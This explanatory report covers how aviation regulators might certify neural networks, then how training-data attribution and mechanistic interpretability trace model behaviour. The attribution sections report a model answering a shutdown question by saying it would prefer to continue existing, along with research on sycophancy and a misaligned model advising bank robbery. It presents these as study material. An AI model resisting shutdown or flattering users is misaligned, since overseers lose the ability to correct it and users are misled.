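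The objective on generalisation is meant to recover the most valuable feature of a low-level requirement, its coverage of every case in its range. It requires a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on those the developers measured. Suppose a network gets 1% of 10,000 independent test inputs wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is no more than √(ln 20 / 20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, above that 1%. If the team had tried 20 networks on the same test set and kept the best, the margin would be √(ln 400 / 20,000), or 1.7 points. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any comparison of several models on the test set.

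Developers can also bound the true error rate without a test set, using the training data and the complexity of the network, but simple versions of this bound are too loose to be useful. For a network with 1,000 32-bit weights and 100,000 independent training examples, the simplest version allows the true error rate to be 33 percentage points higher than the rate in training. With a million weights, it allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. Like the runway tests that Durand and colleagues discuss, both kinds of bound limit only the average error, and only if the mix of inputs in flight matches the data.

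Robustness tests come closest to the search for unintended functions. If a slight change in brightness makes the network miss an aircraft, the developers have found unintended behaviour. But these tests cover only the pictures the developers tried and slight variations of them, whereas a coverage tool accounts for every line of a program.

EASA divides explainability by audience. Pilots need information that helps them use an output, while developers and certifiers need technical explanations that let them trace and justify the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected an output. A heatmap for the tiny pedestrian network might reveal the fault by highlighting the crossing stripes as strongly as the person, but it would explain only one picture at a time. Where full insight into a network isn't possible, EASA expects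 additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk, so it doesn't require a complete mechanistic explanation for approval.

### The draft joint standard

The SAE and EUROCAE committee that published the 2021 Statement of Concerns is turning similar ideas into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples before it enters service and then leave the weights fixed. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, so developers can't use it if the hazard assessment results in level A or B.

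The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. For the camera network, this would include the code that resizes each picture and converts the network's output into a position. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the constituent as a single entity for assurance. Engineers trace system requirements to it, and existing standards such as DO-178C still govern the software and hardware that implement it. Under the draft, a trace can end at the constituent's boundary, and inside it engineers rely on evidence about data, training and performance instead.

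In its slides, the committee equates safety in machine learning with performing at set thresholds and accepting some error. Someone at the system level therefore has to decide how many errors the aircraft can tolerate, as SMIRK's developers had to for missed pedestrians.

The standard is late. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. By that June, the planned date had moved to the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. As of October 2026, manufacturers are therefore probably still working from drafts.

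### EASA's proposed rules

EASA has been writing binding rules to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation's own approval rules, as the Act requires. On 10 November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it includes supervised and unsupervised learning (training on data without labels), and a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

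In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that developers may find it hard to describe a trained model's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

EASA published its third concept paper for comment on 3 June 2026. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, EASA treats a description of the permitted operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The operational domain describes these conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain gives finer detail for the AI component. For the camera network, the operational design domain might specify daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres and other aircraft between 500 metres and 3 kilometres away. After an incident, an investigator could establish whether the network had been operating within these limits.

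That answers a narrower question than a trace does. Suppose the network misses a white glider against a cloud at 2 kilometres, in good visibility. The record rules out one explanation, because the input was within the permitted conditions, but an engineer can't use it to find a requirement or decision to correct. Developers also have to connect the two domains to the network. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds EASA's guidance on turning system-level assumptions into evidence about learning limited, and calls traceability between the operational domain, the design domain and the networks a key remaining challenge. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of showing that a developer has covered the whole design domain, and tries out a method on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance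 system.

EASA (2026) announced that the third concept paper also extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Reinforcement learning weakens the link from requirements to data, because the model generates much of its own training data. In mefby's account, the first V of the process now manages "scenarios" as well as data. Engineers could presumably trace a requirement to the simulated situations and rewards used in training, but what the model does in those situations also depends on what it has already learned. The joint standard leaves reinforcement learning to its second issue. Comments on EASA's concept paper closed on 12 August 2026, so its final text may differ.

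### Judging the process or the network

The FAA's emphasis differs from EASA's. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on development processes instead of on evaluating the network that will fly. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and then provide evidence from the deployed system. The table applies these characteristics, with invented figures, to a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

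| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision: agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Within 500 feet of the expected altitude in 99% of examples |
| Behaviour: outputs inside and outside the design domain | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the permitted range |
| Expected error: a statistical measure of error in use | Average error below 200 feet |
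| Level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that each error is below 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity: change in output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by at most 500 feet |
| Data completeness: data throughout the range of valid inputs | Examples for every combination of weight and temperature band |

D'Amour and colleagues' experiments support the FAA's position, because copies of their eye-disease network made by the same process behaved differently on images from an unfamiliar camera. EASA's approach is better for rare inputs, since measurements of the finished network may include few of them, while a review of the data can reveal that a whole category is missing. The two positions overlap, because EASA also requires measured performance on independent data, and the FAA's last characteristic concerns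 the data developers used to build the model.

The FAA's definition of "unintended" could cause trouble. It counts a network's output as intended behaviour if the input lies within the design domain and as unintended otherwise, whereas an unintended function in DO-178C's sense can appear under any conditions. The FAA's definition suits a network whose only output is an altitude, because engineers can score every output as more or less wrong. It would work poorly for a language model, since the misaligned GPT-4o advised robbing a bank in reply to an ordinary question.

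If the regulators don't converge, a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues think the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They recommend that both regulators endorse the joint standard once it is published and run pilot projects together.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications, and Collins Aerospace supplied an early one. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that takes a lot of computing power. Collins gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

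- the network's architecture, intended use and operating conditions
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected it, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle new questions case by case. The network received no concessions for being only one part of a larger piece of software.

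Collins and the FAA deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at level D, and the pilot can reject a bad suggestion. The older algorithm presumably also let Collins calculate the right answer for any input, which no developer can do for pedestrian recognition. Most importantly, a conventional program at level D wouldn't have needed low-level requirements or structural coverage either, so the FAA didn't have to accept a substitute for them.

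Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that the project shows machine learning can be certified under existing processes. The issue paper supports a narrower conclusion, because it settles how an applicant may show compliance but does not approve a product. They expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether EASA has granted any. The agency's overview for the September 2026 conference lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

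### What the exclusion of levels A and B implies

Like the joint standard, EASA initially accepts no neural networks at levels A or B. A manufacturer can't avoid this restriction by giving a network a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. The regulators therefore seem to consider the substitutes good enough where a failure would cause a major problem, such as a sharp increase in the crew's workload, but not where it could kill people.

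The amount of testing required suggests a similar boundary. For large aircraft, regulators generally want failures with major effects (level C) to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for level B and once in a billion for level A. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three times as many hours without a failure. With 1,000 simulators running nonstop in real time, that would take about 12 days for level C, more than 3 years for level B and 342 years for level A. Developers of conventional software don't have to meet these figures by testing, because regulators rely on low-level requirements, traces and coverage instead. A network lacks these, so its developers have to rely more on measured performance, which becomes impractical to demonstrate at the strictest levels.

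The exclusion may also reflect caution about anything new. In its slides, the committee presents the limit as protection against the uncertainties of novelty. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's position to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and they expect the agency to revisit its position as those techniques improve.

EASA may already be considering a way to relax the limits. According to mefby, the third concept paper proposes that a system with a demonstrable net safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure would be catastrophic. Depending on the final conditions, this could lower some functions from level B to level C. A network that warned pilots of aircraft they would otherwise miss might then be approved because it prevented more accidents than it caused, even though its errors would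 be no easier to trace.

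## Tracing behaviour back to training data

Suppose a neural network fails to detect a white glider against a cloud in a camera image, although the aircraft was flying within the permitted conditions. An investigator can't trace the failure into the weights, but could try to find out which training pictures led to it. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples made a model behave as it does.

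Most tracing methods try to answer a question that Koh and Liang (2017) asked in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which is how a model's predictions would differ if a given example had been left out of its training data. The direct test is to remove the example and train again. Doing this for every example in a dataset of a million pictures would take a million training runs, so researchers look for ways to estimate the answer from the model they already have.

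### Influence functions

Koh and Liang used influence functions, a technique from statistics. Let θ be the model's weights, *n* the number of training examples, and L(z, θ) the loss on an example z. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss. Removing z subtracts L(z, θ)/*n* from that average, which changes the weights that minimise it.

At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, that gradient becomes approximately HΔ, where H describes how the loss curves. At the new minimum, HΔ must equal the gradient of the share that is gone, which is approximately ∇L(z)/*n*. Solving for Δ gives the estimate:

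Δ ≈ (1/*n*) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- Δ is the shift in the weights when z is removed.
- 1/*n* is the share of one example in the average.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained weights. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, since the weights no longer have to fit z.
- H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place and the shift is small.

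In a toy case, a model has one weight, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with half the squared error as the loss. The best weight is their mean, 4. For the number 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. Removing 10 should therefore shift the weight by an estimated ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The true shift is −2, from 4 to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the original average. Removing the number 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the true shift is −1.5 divided by the remaining ¾, or −2. The estimate is local, so it is accurate only for changes too small to alter the curvature much. With 1,000 numbers instead of four, it would be off by only 0.1%. But removing many examples at once brings the error back. If both 3 and 10 are removed from the original four, the estimated shift is 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25, while the true shift is −2.5.

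The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. In the tiny pedestrian network, for example, the loss is flat along all pairs of weights that add up to 6, so H has no inverse. Researchers can add a little artificial curvature to make the calculation possible, but the result then estimates something slightly different.

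Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the true changes. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between estimated and true changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential pictures. They retrained that network from its finished weights instead of from scratch, which probably improved the match by keeping the network close to where the estimate is valid.

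They also showed how an investigator might use the method. They removed most of the children from a data set of diabetic patients, then trained a simple statistical model on 20,000 patients to predict who would soon return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of them were larger than the one for being a child. But when the method was applied to one of the errors, the four children turned out to be 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

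### Testing attribution on subsets of the data

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) argues that judging attribution by whether the examples it picks look relevant is unreliable, because two pictures can look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other. The paper instead proposes a test called the linear datamodeling score.

Suppose a method gives three training pictures the scores 5, 2 and −1 for one of a network's outputs. Adding up the scores predicts an output of 7 for a network trained on the first two pictures, 4 for the first and third, and 1 for the second and third. Researchers train a network on each pair and check whether the real outputs come in the same order. The method's overall grade is the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs, which is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 for guessing. In practice, researchers use a few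 hundred random subsets of a full dataset.

*Datamodels* (2022) describes a method that does well on such a test. It trained many networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and then fitted the scores that best predicted each output from the list of pictures used. The predictions almost perfectly matched the results for new subsets when those results were averaged over 100 networks trained on the same subset. Good scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, so few developers could use the method on a large model.

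TRAK needs only a handful of trained networks. It approximates each one with a simpler model whose response to removing a training example is well understood, and compresses the gradients to save computation. Park and colleagues report that it can match datamodels with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. They found it much better at predicting the results of retraining than earlier influence estimates, which did poorly on standard image and language tasks.

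### Following the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) set out to predict how one particular network would have turned out with different training data, rather than the average of many networks. To make this possible, it fixed the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. TRAK was much less accurate on this harder task.

Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of training to calculate how a slight change in each example's weight would affect the output. Suppose the single example in the one-weight network from earlier counts with weight *s*, where 1 means normal and 0 means absent. Two steps of gradient descent take *w* from 1 to 1 + 1.6*s* − 0.32*s*², which is 2.28 when *s* is 1. The slope at that point is 0.96, so the method predicts that *w* would be 0.96 lower without the example, when it would actually be 1.28 lower.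 The slope is exact, but the straight-line prediction is only a local approximation, and removing this example removes the entire dataset.

The straight-line approximation works very well when only a small part of the data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples and retrained the models. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and real losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

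These are the best figures for attribution in a modern language model, but Ilyas and Engstrom obtained them by fine-tuning Gemma-2B and didn't trace anything back to its pretraining data. They also removed examples at random, whereas an investigator would want to remove those with the highest scores. Doing that could change the model more than a linear approximation can predict. The method also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the data have regular effects, and many standard procedures aren't smooth. Finally, explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

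Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of outputs with the same amount of computation as a single output, and a few well-chosen combinations are enough to approximate the rest. They report better results than comparable methods on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights, which is small by current standards.

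Fixing the random seed also narrows the question, because no training example is responsible for the differences between networks trained from different seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as the change in the spread of results over many training runs. In one small experiment, removing a certain data point made the predictions vary much more from run to run but hardly changed their average, so a method that measures only averages would have missed the effect.

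An investigator explaining a failure in a network that is already flying needs to know how a data point affected that network. Someone approving a training process, as under EASA's learning assurance, should care more about how the data point affects the spread of results across training runs. A data point that makes those results erratic is a weakness in the process, even if the first network happens to be good.

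### Attribution in large language models

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, much larger than anyone had tried before. They approximated H with smaller tables that a computer can invert (Grosse, Bae et al., *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*).

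In one case, an AI assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts only shared phrases with this answer, such as a news report about a government with no right to "continue existing". In the largest model, the most influential texts shared the answer's theme. The top text was a passage from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. If the influence scores are right, the largest model drew on stories about wanting to live, which developers are unlikely to have listed as training data for conversations about shutdown.

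But Grosse and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the scores are an answer to the original question. Influence functions had turned out to be a poor match for the results of retraining neural networks, so Grosse and colleagues follow *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), which reinterprets the estimate as the answer to a more local question about changes close to the trained weights. They checked their figures against the answer to that question. They also searched only part of the pretraining data and ignored fine-tuning, although the assistant in the shutdown case was a fine-tuned model. Finally, they found that influence was spread over many texts.

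Later tests of influence functions were often discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports consistently poor results in most settings it covers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of deleting or reweighting training examples.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test on pretraining data, in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property of sentences, such as "himself" or "herself" referring back to the subject, and trained one model on a full collection of texts and another on the same collection without the sentences that had the property. They then looked only at cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they had good reason to think the missing sentences had made the difference. For each case, they counted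 how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential had the property. The table gives the best result from three influence methods, for models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a suitable quantity word | There are few cars | Up to 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% |
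| Words that need a negation or similar | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of texts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Same | 26% |

An ordinary keyword search did better on reflexive pronouns, where all ten of its results had the property, but worse than the best influence method on most of the other properties. The influence methods' results also depend on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Without that comparison, which an investigator may not be able to make, the methods did much worse on two of the four grammatical properties.

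A method may be right to select a sentence without the property. "The boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and most of the other sentences were related to the property in a similar way. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test whether removing those sentences would have changed the model, so their results don't show how often the methods were wrong and how often the model had learned from sources that a person wouldn't expect.

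The results for facts suggest that the second explanation matters. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part. The share of facts that the Wikipedia model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Its accuracy on most of these facts apparently didn't depend on the sentences that state them, although the filter may have missed some of those sentences. With the most consistent influence method, 66% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts.

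Influence functions usually measure how each training example affects the loss on a whole answer, which depends on the answer's topic and wording as well as on the trait under investigation. In *Concept Influence* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues instead measure each example's effect on the model's internal representation of the trait. They report that this finds the relevant examples more directly.

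### Causes spread over many examples

Even a perfect ranking may not give developers a short list of examples to remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy by filtering the data used in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers measured how this training changed the model's internal activity, and ranked each pair by how strongly it pushed in the direction of that change. In earlier work by another group, removing 30,000 pairs with this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy at all. The researchers conclude that many pairs each contribute a little to sycophancy.

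Part of the cause may also lie in earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive points in the training of several open models, and found that it was largely in place before preference training began. The four most sycophantic datasets for each model all came from the preceding stage, in which the model imitates example answers. Attributing behaviour to stages and datasets is coarser than attributing it to single examples, but it may be more useful to an assessor. The assessor can ask the developer why it included a particular dataset, whereas nobody made a separate decision about each of 60,000 pairs.

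### Behaviour learned through reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so leaving out one answer has two effects. It changes the weights directly, and the changed weights then produce different answers for the model to train on later. *RL-IF* (2026) calls these the optimisation effect and the sampling effect, and proposes an estimate that covers both over many rounds of training. Earlier work, such as *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), measured an answer's influence only within a single round.

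Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. He gave a small language model ten examples in which the made-up word "frobnitz" leads to the made-up word "QZXBT". Then, early in reinforcement learning, he gave a bonus to some of the answers containing "QZXBT". In a very similar earlier experiment with three seeds, removing the answers with a bonus and retraining had made the behaviour less frequent by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers had made no difference. The answers with a bonus were therefore a real cause that a good attribution method should have been able to find.

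The methods mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything. Among those steps, they did no better than chance at picking the answers responsible for the behaviour. Overall, about 40% of the answers they picked were among those responsible, compared with 9% by chance. But Nautiyal did about as well by ranking the steps by how much they changed the weights, without using any information about the behaviour. This ranking worked because, in this type of training, a step changes the weights only if some answers score higher than others, and the bonus created such differences.

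Nautiyal then tried to tell single answers apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.62 with one set of answers from a trained model and 0.53 with a fresh set from the same model. A more promising result was that the gradient for the made-up word itself, instead of for the whole answer, pointed in the expected direction on all three seeds. Nautiyal is an independent researcher who worked alone with one small model and one artificial behaviour, so attribution may work better elsewhere. But before claiming to have traced a behaviour to particular answers, researchers should rule out the simpler explanations he found.

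### Finding matching text

OLMoTrace, presented by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, avoids estimates of influence altogether. It searches trillions of training tokens for passages that also occur word for word in a model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The program splits the answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it finds the longest stretch that also occurs in the training data. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the data, which makes this about as easy as looking up a word in a dictionary.
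3. It adjusts the ends so that they don't cut through words.
4. It drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.

One match for an answer about the singer Celine Dion is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". An assessor can check a match by reading the document, but can't check an influence score this way. This makes the program useful for finding out whether a model repeats private or copyrighted text.

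A match isn't evidence of cause, however. If the phrase occurs in 500 documents, training the model without the one on the screen would probably change nothing, and the model might have produced the phrase without seeing any of them. The program can also miss a real source that the model has reworded. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables was enough to hide the source of longer passages, because each new name interrupts the match.

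### From behaviour to data, and from intent to behaviour

A requirement trace leads from what somebody wanted to the part of the product that is supposed to do it, while attribution leads from something the model did to data. Records of how and why the team chose the data can connect the two. Suppose attribution links the missed glider to 30 pictures of white birds against clouds, labelled "no aircraft". The provenance record might show that the team added them in version 4 of the dataset, and the design rationale might state that version 3 had raised too many false alarms about birds. An engineer could then see that the team had met one requirement but compromised another. The pictures alone would not have revealed this, because an example can influence the model whether the team included it for a good reason, a bad one or none.

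Attribution also works only on behaviour that somebody has already seen, whereas an engineer who reads a conventional trace backwards can discover an unintended function that nobody has seen in action. Attribution cannot show that a requirement is met either, because a model may have learned from the right pictures and still fail on new ones.

Tracing is weakest when a fault comes from something missing in the data. Suppose the tiny pedestrian network was trained on 1,000 pictures of pedestrians on crossings. Removing any one picture still gives weights of 3 and 3, so each has an influence of zero, although together they taught the network to rely on crossing stripes. Pictures of pedestrians away from crossings would have prevented the fault, but they aren't in the dataset and so can't appear in any ranking. In the hospital case, the gap was found because four children remained in the data.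 Reviewing the data against its specification is a better way to find cases that are missing entirely.

A developer has some room to mislead through the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the desired claim. A developer accused of training on bad data could look for a method that attributes the behaviour to something else. Sindlinger and colleagues add that well-meaning users may also blame the wrong data and remove it. An assessor can reduce the first risk by having the method agreed before anyone sees the results.

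For the second, the best protection is to test the explanation. The developer can remove the suspect examples, retrain, and repeat the test that revealed the failure, then do the same with an equal number of random examples. If the failure disappears only when the suspect examples are removed, the assessor has good evidence of its cause and of a way to correct it. A team can easily afford this for a small camera network, and often for the fine-tuning of a language model. For pretraining, where one run can cost many millions of dollars, the developer will usually have to run the experiment on a smaller model, and the assessor must judge whether the larger one would respond in the same way.

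## Reconstructing a network's workings after training

Removing suspect pictures and retraining can show that the pictures caused a failure, but not how the network arrives at the wrong answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out by examining the trained network's weights and the outputs of its units, looking for a description that a person can follow and check. This resembles recovering the design of old software whose documents are lost, except that no documents explaining the weights ever existed.

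### A network that adds

The clearest success involves a very simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 20 make 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

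At first the network only memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also began to get nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

Nanda and colleagues found that it treats each number as a position on a dial. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 turns the dial by 14/113 of a full turn, or *w* = 2π × 14/113 in radians. Adding 113 turns it exactly 14 times and brings it back to where it started. The dial therefore ignores multiples of 113, as the task requires. For the inputs *a* and *b*, the calculation goes like this:

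1. The input weights produce the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The middle of the network combines them into cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and into the sine of the same angle.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights calculate cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*).
4. The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

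If *c* is right, *a*+*b*−*c* is either 0 or 113, so every dial is back at its starting point and every cosine is 1, its maximum. For any other *c*, every cosine is below 1, because 113 is prime and so no dial returns exactly to its starting point in fewer than 113 steps.

A single frequency would leave only a tiny margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because eight steps make 112/113 of a turn. When all five frequencies count equally, that answer's total is only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 too high or too low and score about 2.6.

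Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the network. If it is correct, the output weights should consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. They do, and the remainder is under 0.55%. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units' outputs with the formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Any of these predictions could have failed, so their success is much better evidence for the account than its plausibility alone.

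The network's results on unseen pairs stayed poor until about pass 9,400 and then improved suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the mechanism had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. A developer who watched only the test results would have had no warning of the new ability.

However, an assessor needs the explanation less here than almost anywhere else, because the requirement is complete and a computer can test all 12,769 pairs in moments. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and the researchers knew which mathematics to look for once they noticed the repeating patterns. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis would be harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some have no known formula to compare the network with.

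### Features and sparse autoencoders

In a larger network, most units respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer in a network that processes camera images has two units. A pedestrian gives the outputs (4, 1), a cyclist gives (1, 4) and a lamp post gives (3, 3). Both units respond to all three objects, so neither unit has a useful name, but each object produces a different pattern across the pair. Researchers call such a pattern a feature if it corresponds to something a person can recognise. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has units.

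To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the outputs of the first. It converts those outputs into a much longer list of feature strengths, then rebuilds them from the list. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt outputs and the number and strength of active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few features. People, or another AI model, then read the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature.

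The preference for few features can lead the autoencoder to the wrong ones. If a pedestrian and a cyclist appear together and their patterns add up, the outputs are (5, 5). The autoencoder can rebuild these outputs from the pedestrian and cyclist features or from a stronger activation of the lamp post feature alone, and the penalty favours the lamp post feature.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. They also showed that features can affect behaviour. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

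### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) described a method for following the steps from one feature to the next. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model.

The method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts a layer's outputs from the inputs to that layer and earlier ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the outputs from the outputs themselves. The researchers can therefore substitute the transcoder for part of the model to get a "replacement model" made of features. They then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible next words, and error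 nodes, which represent whatever the features failed to reproduce. Each arrow has a number for how much one node contributes to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important ones.

One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer. The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

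Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues published figures on how much the method leaves unexplained.

| Measure | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight | Not given | About a quarter |
| Prompts on which the replacement model favoured the same next token | 50% | Not given |
| Average error in reproducing the layers' outputs | About 11.5% | 21.7% |

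The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test, because the researchers excluded tokens that the small model predicted with more than 80% confidence. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs also don't explain attention, a central part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced its answer, B, to a feature for the text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

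Each graph covers only one prompt, which is an even greater limitation for tracing requirements. A requirement to refuse dangerous requests applies however the request is worded. Lindsey and colleagues found "harmful request" features that combine signals from many specific kinds of harm and apparently formed during fine-tuning. An engineer might reasonably link the requirement to those features, but features are often narrower than their names suggest. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. An engineer who linked a requirement to one feature could easily overlook others that do the same job in different contexts.

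### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

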